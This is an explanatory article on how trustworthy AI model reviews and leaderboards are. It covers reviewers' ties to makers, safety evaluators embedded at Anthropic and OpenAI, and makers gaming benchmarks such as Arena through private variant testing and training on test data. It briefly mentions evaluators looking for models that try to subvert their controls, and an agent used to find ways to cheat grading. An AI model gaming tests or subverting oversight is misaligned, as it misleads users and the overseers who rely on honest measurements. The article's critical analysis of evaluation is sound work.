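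Hands-on reviews used to have a clear advantage in speed, but this matters less now that measurement firms can test a model before its release and publish results on release day. Hands-on reviews are still more relevant, though formal testers are working on that too. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights that depend on how often the work requires each ability. The finance index gives 30% to long office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant should find this more useful than a general score, but the index still only reweights general tests, so a firm with unusual spreadsheets will have to try the model on them.

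### Does it take months?

Goedecke thinks nobody can tell whether a new model is good from benchmark scores or quick impressions. Benchmarks cover a tiny part of real work, and makers have every reason to aim at them because the scores affect their fortunes. Every new model arrives with strong scores, so the scores don't help separate good models from weak ones. As for quick impressions, trick questions have become too easy for good models, or else they catch strong and weak ones alike. And when models are asked to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it's hard to say whether one that puts the feet on the pedals is better than one that adds spokes to the wheels.

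The remaining method is to test models on real work. Goedecke often works on a problem, gives the same problem to a model, and compares the results. This is slow because reviewers have to struggle with a problem themselves before they can tell whether the model's solution is any good. It also gets harder as models improve. A weak chess player who loses every game can't tell a strong program from a much stronger one, and would conclude that chess programs stopped improving decades ago.

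The argument about real work is persuasive, and long use does catch faults that a short test misses. Someone who gives a model ten jobs a day will probably meet a fault that affects one job in 500 within a few months. But Goedecke's main example doesn't support the conclusion well. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the general impression was that it was weak, and Goedecke took about three months to decide that it was excellent for long coding jobs. Yet on launch day, OpenAI had published the highest score reported until then on SWE-bench Verified. In this case, the benchmark was a more accurate early guide than people's impressions.

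Long use doesn't remove bias either. A person who spends three months with one model learns its habits and stops trying the others, so their comparison is less fair than it was in the first week. The programmers in METR's study were experienced and doing familiar work, and they still misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Reviews based on months of use can also arrive too late to help a buyer. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a buyer who waited three months for a settled opinion of Fable 5 would have got it at about the time Fable 5.1 came out. That opinion might partly apply to the newer model, since successive models from one maker have a good deal in common, but buyers can't count on it. The wait is probably worthwhile for a company about to build a product around one model, but a decent answer within a week is more useful to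 someone choosing a subscription than a better one months later.

### Doing both

Hands-on reviews and formal evaluation combine well, and most of the useful techniques take little effort. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes an informal test in which he asked several models, ten times each, to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone. Each model's ratings varied little, but ratings differed a lot between models. The repeated answers showed that this difference was a stable trait, which a single answer from each model could not have distinguished from chance.

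A reviewer with time to judge 50 answers will learn more about a model's general quality from 50 different jobs than from ten jobs run five times each. But it is still worth repeating a job a few times if an erratic model would do harm there.

A small company could test two models with about 50 jobs from its own files. Before anyone sees an answer, somebody writes down what a good result must contain, because people who have seen the answers can easily pick criteria that suit the model they prefer. Both models get the same files and instructions, and a colleague removes the models' names from the results and shuffles the order. The people who normally do the work then choose the better result in each pair. At ten minutes a pair, this takes about eight hours and should detect a preference of 70% or more. Establishing a preference of 60% would take over 30 hours, and most companies should buy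 the cheaper model instead of running the longer test.

Two items from a longer checklist by Itzhak and colleagues would improve almost any review. One is to include a neutral rewording of the prompts, since a preference that disappears when the wording changes slightly is weak evidence. The other is to report results separately for different kinds of user, much as Every keeps its testers' ratings separate.

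A rubric will miss anything its author didn't foresee, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's useful questions about Every's missing data. So after the blind comparison, it makes sense to use the winner for a week of ordinary work and keep notes on what goes surprisingly well or badly. Those notes should go into the rubric for the next model, but they shouldn't change the score the winner has already received.

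## Are the reviewers independent of the companies they grade?

Few buyers will run a blind test on 50 of their own tasks, so most rely on someone else's verdict. Nearly every reviewer has some tie to the makers, such as free early access, advertising money, contracts or friends on the staff. A tie weakens a verdict as evidence, even if the verdict is right, because a reviewer with something to lose might have praised a worse model too.

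### Every's ties to the makers

Every has almost all of these ties. When a maker gives it a model before release, Every can publish when interest in that model is highest. The maker then decides whether to give Every early access again.

Shipper told Platformer that he and his colleagues know a lot of people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "you never want to be totally mean to people you're friends with." The makers ask what Every thinks before it publishes. The conversation occasionally gets heated, and someone at a maker tells him they can't see how he could feel that way. Shipper didn't say that any maker had changed a review, but he did say that Every works "in partnership with them" to make AI better. That aim is sensible for a company that builds on AI, but it is odd for an arbiter, because someone who has helped improve a product usually shouldn't review it, even if the help was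 unpaid.

Every's apps also depend on the makers' models and compete with the makers' own apps. Dependence might make a review kinder, and competition might make it harsher. Readers can't tell which effect is larger for a given model, so marking every verdict down a little won't correct for any bias.

Anthropic has apparently bought advertising from Every, which grades its models. BuySellAds, which sells advertising space for publishers, lists Claude among Every's past sponsors. The listing gives no dates or amounts, and the sponsorship may not have coincided with any review. Advertisers can also buy spots that the host reads aloud on *AI & I*, Shipper's own podcast. Bolden's *Working With Every*, on Every's help site, invites companies to discuss newsletter sponsorships, podcast sponsorships and "content partnerships," but doesn't explain how Every handles a sponsor whose model is under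 review. An undated media kit from Every reserves the right to cancel ads that don't suit its content, such as those for casinos and adult websites. The kit priced an ad in the Sunday digest at $800, which is too little to be worth risking a reputation for, but a large partnership would be more worrying.

Every started selling consulting in February 2025, according to *Dan Shipper*, Every's archive of his articles. An unofficial compilation about Every puts its subscription revenue at $1.2 million a year and its expected consulting revenue at $1 million to $2 million. The figures seem to date from 2025 and may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, consulting clients mattered about as much to Every's revenue as subscribers did. Consulting gives Every a reason to judge models accurately, since a client who follows bad advice may not come back. It could also make Every reluctant to give a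 bad review to a model that its clients have just adopted.

The investors are probably the least important tie. Mascarenhas, in *Why One Startup Is Telling Investors Not to Wire the Money*, reported that Every had raised $2 million from a co-founder of LinkedIn, whom YesPress' *Dan Shipper & Nathan Baschez* identifies as Reid Hoffman. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board until 2023. He also joined the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner, in 2017. But the $2 million is small next to the $17.5 million that Every raised later, and there is no sign that Hoffman has any say in the reviews.

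Other writers have disclosed ties like these. Newton opened his interview with Shipper by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Willison keeps a public list of everything of value he receives in connection with his writing, including a free GitHub conference ticket from Microsoft.

But disclosure helps less than one might hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal this incentive than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

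### Who gets invited back

Early access could bias reviews as a whole without changing any reviewer's opinion. Suppose a maker gives a mediocre model to 100 testers, who all review it honestly. Half are generous and praise such a model 60% of the time, and the other half are strict and praise it 20% of the time, so 40 of the 100 reviews are favorable. If the maker invites back only those 40 testers, 30 will be generous and 10 strict, and they will praise the next mediocre model 50% of the time. If the maker again invites back only the testers who gave praise, the figure will rise to 56%.

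These numbers are invented, and makers may not choose testers this way. The reviewer Every criticized Sonnet 5 in July, then reviewed Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished Every. But makers don't normally publish their tester lists, so outsiders would struggle to detect a gradual shift toward friendly testers.

### Testers that sell to makers, or compete with them

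Cognition trains its own models and keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so it could train a model on the test and outsiders would have no direct way to find out. Its record is reassuring so far. Lu and colleagues included no Cognition model in the first results they discussed, and they offered the test to all model makers. Cognition also published version 2.0, on which its own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. A company that wanted its benchmark to make its products look good would be very unlikely to publish that version.

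Some of the influence would be harder to notice. Lu and colleagues used Devin, Cognition's own agent, to look for ways to cheat the grading, and then fixed the weaknesses it found, so FrontierCode is probably best protected against the tricks Devin would find. If anything, this puts Devin at a disadvantage, but it shows how a tester's own products can shape a test without anyone intending to favor them.

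Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, sells evaluation services to some of the makers whose models it ranks. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It started selling the services that September, and by the end of the year its sales were running at about $30 million a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Arena and OpenAI.

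Artificial Analysis publishes its index for free. It earns money from businesses that subscribe to its research and from companies in the AI industry, including model makers, that pay for private benchmarking. The founders say nobody can pay for a better place in the public rankings. They also test through accounts in other names, so a company can't give them better service than ordinary customers get.

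Arena and Artificial Analysis have less freedom than Every to favor a particular maker, because voters decide Arena's rankings and a published formula determines Artificial Analysis's index. They have more freedom when they write the rules, which affect every maker, though not equally. Still, Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic before the launch of Sonnet 5 and published the unfavorable finding that the model cost more per task than Opus 4.8.

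Scale AI has a more serious conflict of interest. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale mainly sells training data, but it also publishes leaderboards and created SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Google and OpenAI had both bought data from Scale, and they moved to cut back their business with it after the deal.

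Meta's stake in Scale doesn't alter the tasks Scale has already published, but it matters for private tasks and for scores Scale produces itself. If Scale ranks one of Meta's models above its rivals, readers should seek a second opinion. They have much less reason to doubt Scale's comparison of a Claude model with a Gemini model, since Meta competes with both.

### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems so hard that the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

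Few people noticed OpenAI's role until January 2025, when a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and answers, except the answers to a set of 50 questions that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

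Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%.

The two tests used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's and 290 for Epoch's, but this can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set included the original 180 problems and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the original set. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or let the model think for longer. The public o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a second, lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch later measured. Together these differences could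 account for the gap without any training on the answers, though they don't rule out such training.

Epoch took OpenAI's money but still published a score less than half of the one OpenAI had advertised. The secrecy did more damage than the money, because in December readers took 25.2% for a result on an outsider's test, when OpenAI had paid for the test, had most of the answers and had run the model itself.

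### When the seller pays the grader

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) modeled a certifier that has no competitors and collects its fees from the sellers it grades. In the basic version of his model, the certifier tells buyers nothing.

Suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows what its product is worth. The certifier can measure quality perfectly, but it announces only that it has certified the product. If every seller buys a certificate, buyers will pay $50 for a certified product, because that is the average value. They will assume the worst about an uncertified product and pay nothing for it. So even a seller with a $90 product will pay a fee of just under $50, because it would otherwise earn nothing. The certifier ends up with nearly all the money in the market, and buyers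 know no more than before.

No reviewer of AI models has that much power, because makers can publish their own scores and reviewers compete with one another. In Lizzeri's model, competition among certifiers can restore full disclosure. But it can also make things worse if sellers choose whose grade the public sees.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modeled agencies that rate bonds and collect a fee from the issuer only if the issuer decides to use the rating. An agency that discovers a bad bond can say so and lose the fee, or it can call the bond good and risk its reputation. Put simply, it gains by inflating the rating when

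fee > (chance of exposure) × (future profits lost if exposed).

In one model of credit rating agencies, the agencies inflate ratings more during booms, when failures are rare and more investors take ratings at face value. Adding a second agency can leave investors worse off because the issuer can choose the better of the two ratings.

The AI industry is booming, and many readers take rankings at face value. Makers seldom pay directly for a public review, but continued early access can serve as payment. If a reviewer values that access at $50,000 and would lose $1 million in future business if readers caught it lying, a soft review is profitable only when the chance of being caught is below 5%. Calling a terrible model brilliant would carry a much higher risk than that, but leaving out a complaint or writing "promising" instead of "disappointing" would be fairly safe.

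### The auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions, and they traditionally chose and paid that auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

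Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the factory for money. Engineers went back to recheck a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Better auditors can't fully explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on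 average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. AI reviewers meet few of its conditions:

| Condition in Gujarat | Do AI reviewers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No. Makers choose who gets early access, and reviewers choose what to review |
| Pay from a central pool | Partly. METR relies on donations and some writers on subscribers, but others sell services or ads to makers |
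| Rechecks of a random sample | Rarely. Others can rerun public benchmarks, but nobody can repeat a week of work at Every |
| Pay for accuracy | Not directly, though a good reputation may bring in more readers and customers |

Random assignment would be the easiest of these to copy. A maker could let an outside body draw its early testers from a list of qualified reviewers. Testers would then not have to fear that the maker would cut off their access, and the maker could not gradually shift toward friendly testers.

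AI reviews are not necessarily as unreliable as Gujarat's old audits, though. The factories' auditors wrote for a regulator that could punish the factories, so an honest reading could seriously harm the client. The people who breathed the air also had no easy way to check the numbers.

### Would readers notice a soft review?

People who pay for reviews want to know which model to use, so a reviewer who keeps recommending disappointing models should lose subscribers. This pressure is weaker at Every because the same subscription includes the company's apps, and a customer who no longer trusts the Vibe Checks may keep paying for an app such as Cora.

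Readers can also check a review by trying the model. It may take years to find out that a credit rating was wrong, but anyone who buys a model on a reviewer's advice will have an opinion of it within days. This limits large exaggerations but not small ones.

Rival reviewers also act as a check, but they disagree so often for honest reasons that one overly lenient review might not stand out. A reviewer who had been too lenient with Sonnet 5 would have found plenty of satisfied users who agreed.

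The most convincing part of the defense is that Every does publish critical reviews. When Newton asked about the Sonnet 5 review, Shipper admitted that makers would prefer Every not to publish "a big thing saying this model sucks," but said that if his staff feel that way, many other people probably will too. The review wasn't a very demanding test of his independence, since Every had recently given a glowing review to Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5. Still, it told subscribers not to bother with a new product from a company that supplies Every, has apparently bought ads from it and employs Shipper's friends.

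Every's ties therefore seem more likely to affect its wording and emphasis than to turn a bad review into a good one. Readers can partly adjust for this by giving more weight to criticism from a reviewer with reasons to be polite, and less to its praise.

### Safety evaluators inside the companies

Makers have recently begun to set terms for outside evaluators who work inside the company and test models for danger rather than usefulness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that these evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access.

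*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, quotes the terms of METR's access. The six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information.

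METR uses a significant amount of free AI service from AI companies, but it doesn't accept funding from them or donations from employees of the leading ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this funding policy isn't enough. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's stronger objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic except what Anthropic chooses to grant. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

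OpenAI's evaluators have tighter limits. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

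| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker can have removed | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, on request, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Can the evaluator discuss the removals? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
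| Special limits | None beyond the set categories | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on Apollo matters because an employee's private doubts often show an outsider where to look. Apollo can still follow up such a lead, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this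 kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which removes one of the main reasons to work inside the company, since other people can test the released models anyway. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which product reviewers could easily do too.

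Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. The redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 were much more limited. According to Sato, who works at METR, they covered only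 some details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and none of them affected the conclusions.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to please the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

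Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the main report, though. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it couldn't give the committee the full version because the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Every has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does, but anyone who doubts its verdict on Sonnet 5 can try the model.

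## Can makers tune their models to the reviewers' tests?

Makers can tune a model to a test they know about, which raises its score even if the model gets no better at anything else. A reviewer with no ties to any maker can therefore still publish a misleading score. The best-documented case concerns Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and sells evaluation services to some of the models' makers.

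### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, type a request and get answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, calling it a tie, or rejecting both. The models' names appear only after that choice. The site chooses the two models, so visitors can't pick a favorite and vote for it.

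Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a single rating, R, and assumes that only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Suppose A is rated 1,300 and B is rated 1,200. The exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes between them. Arena's software adjusts all the ratings together until they make the actual votes as likely as possible.

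The best models have very similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model won only 58% of its votes against the 20th. By the formula, that is a gap of 56 points, or about three per place, so a ten-point error can easily move a model three places. Arena now publishes each model's rank along with the range of places it could hold given the error margins.

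A single rating per model is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million votes and finds that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. The ratings therefore understate how strongly people prefer one version to the other, but correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard's order.

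### Picking the best of ten

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the main study of gaming on Arena, which used data on about two million contests and 243 models. They found that some makers had anonymously tested several unreleased versions of a model on Arena, seen the scores in private, and published only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

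Picking the best score is misleading even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true rating plus some error, and the highest score usually includes a large error in the variant's favor. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 × 10, or about 15 points, too high. Near the top of Arena's leaderboard, 15 points is a difference of about five places.

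| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, if the error is 5 points | If the error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

The top score on any leaderboard tends to be somewhat inflated, even when no maker is gaming the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that each model's score can be right on average while the score of whichever model comes first is too high. Private testing makes this worse by giving one maker many chances at a lucky score.

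Singh and colleagues also tried it themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But the criticism still holds, because noise in the scores is what lets a maker gain by picking the best one. Chance is less likely to explain the 38-point gap, so voters probably did prefer one of the larger variants.

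Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The estimate matches the table if the error is five points, so much of the dispute is about how noisy the scores are. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest bigger gains, but the figures differ between passages, with one giving about 100 points for ten variants and another about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the gain in the original simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary.

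New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences in how much voters like the variants. Suppose ten variants differ in true rating by a standard deviation of ten points, and the measurement error is also ten points. The best score will be about 22 points above the variants' average, and about half of that lead will remain however many people vote. Arena regards this as good because it helps makers find their best models. That view is fair if voters like what buyers need.

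Makers can also train their models on the questions voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many Arena points such training would add, but it suggests that a model can learn to score higher with this kind of judge without getting much better at other tasks.

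### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said in an announcement quoted by Willison that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the version that people could download was a different one, and it later placed 32nd. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

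Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference." But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the entry as experimental. The score misled buyers because they couldn't get the model that received it, even though it came from genuine votes by strangers who didn't know which model they were judging.

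### What Arena changed

In its reply to the study, Arena said that any maker could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it publishes a score only for the model a maker releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first response ignored makers picking their best variant. He wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and their scores.

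Arena has since tightened several rules. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it strengthened a filter that discards votes where the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. In September 2025, it began marking the score of any model its maker had tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people had voted after the release. This went further than Arena's original promise, which covered only makers that tested more than ten models at once.

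Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, would probably have kept Maverick's experimental score off the leaderboard. A maker that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. The rules as of April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a maker choose the standing instructions for its public model, but the current version no longer mentions this.

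Makers can still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the scores private. Arena also still gives them conversation data to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each maker to perhaps three variants at a time. The current rules include neither change, so readers still don't get Willison's footnote.

Hays and colleagues propose a neater remedy, partly because they found that a maker can gain even by openly submitting copies of the same model. Each maker would have to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradicted that ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest of their scores. A maker with two identical copies would have to rank one above the other, and if the lower-ranked copy scored higher by luck, both would get the lower score. The method also makes the whole leaderboard more accurate if makers rank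 their models honestly.

Makers could also commit outright fraud. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could move some models up two or three places, and a combination of methods could move a model up as many as 45. The simulations don't show that any maker has done this. Arena hides the models' names and removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, but hiding names gives limited protection because the researchers could often work out which model had written an answer.

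### Does a pleasant personality win?

Maverick's emoticons fit a common complaint that models win informal tests by being likeable. In 2025, Willison preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet for daily work, but it ranked 20th on Arena. The Decoder reports a similar complaint from a critic who found Claude 3.5 excellent for everyday use, though it ranked low while small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top.

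*RSI Arena* (2026), which built a similar voting site, found that voters prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena corrects for this with style control, which has been the default on its leaderboard since May 2025. Style control adds terms to the rating formula for differences in length and formatting, and estimates their effect from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 57% of the votes only because its answers are longer. The plain formula would rate it 49 points higher. With style control, those points would be counted as an effect of length, and the two models would be rated equally.

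This correction works only for features that software can count, such as headings, so it can't easily account for flattery. It may also remove credit that an answer deserves, because good organization makes an answer easier to read.

The complaint is more convincing for quick votes than for longer reviews like Every's. Someone who votes after one exchange may never check whether the answer was true. Over a week of ordinary work, a model with an appealing personality has many chances to make mistakes, and Every's testers caught spoiled spreadsheets and invented quotations in models they otherwise liked. Still, Claire Vo liked Sonnet 4.6 partly for its personality, and she missed broken features in the models' work that her AI graders caught. Personality could well decide between two models of similar quality, but it is unlikely to earn a poor model a good review after a week of real work.

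### A pelican on a bicycle

Willison's test is much easier to train for than Arena. He asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written as code. The prompt never changes, and the results often get a lot of attention on the forum Hacker News.

*What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argues that a maker that trained for the test would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, Willison would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and poor results would reveal the training. He jokes that his real plan is to trick makers into spending vast sums until one produces a great pelican. He also quotes a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI.

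Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the check that Willison had described. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and gave each prompt three times to seven models from different makers, producing 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated each drawing from one to five for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the famous combination 42nd of 48. These low ranks don't rule out tuning, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated whether each model did better on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together than its other drawings and the other makers' results would predict. No model had a statistically significant advantage on the combination. GLM-5.2 had the largest, at 0.35 points, which chance could easily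 explain. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an apparent advantage on bicycles, but about one false positive is expected in 21 comparisons.

He also looked for signs that the models had memorized a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which no other combination did. But 81% of all drawings with bicycles faced right, and so did 78% of those with pelicans, so this isn't very suspicious.

The study could have missed a fair amount of cheating. Its error margins were about 0.6 points either way, so a model could have gained half a point from training without standing out. Castillo also measured each model's advantage against the average of all seven, which would hide any advantage they shared. If every maker had trained for pelicans, only the raw rankings could have shown it. The low rank of 42nd makes very effective training unlikely, but a modest effort is still plausible.

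flyingpenguin's *AI “Pelican on a Bike” Test Isn’t Going Well* criticizes the judge. Luna comes from the same family as one of the contestants, GPT-5.6 Terra, and nobody checked whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. Castillo acknowledges both points. He replies that a judge that favors Terra's style would raise all of Terra's scores, which wouldn't affect a comparison between Terra's pelicans and its other drawings. The critic is right that this doesn't rule out favoritism toward one particular combination. But such favoritism would distort the main result only if Luna treated one maker's pelicans on bicycles differently from everyone else's, which seems unlikely. Inconsistency is the bigger worry, because a judge that scores erratically can hide a real advantage.

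A maker could also train its model to draw all kinds of things in SVG. According to Castillo, Google openly works on this, and his method can't distinguish such a maker from one whose model is simply good. Customers who need SVG drawings would benefit, but Willison's readers would learn less from the pelican drawing about the model's other abilities.

### Defenses and what they cost

Castillo's approach works for other tests too. A reviewer with a well-known task can write a few dozen similar ones and check whether the model does unusually well on the original. His whole experiment cost about $80. The approach catches only training aimed narrowly at the original task, though, and the new tasks lose some of their value once the reviewer publishes them.

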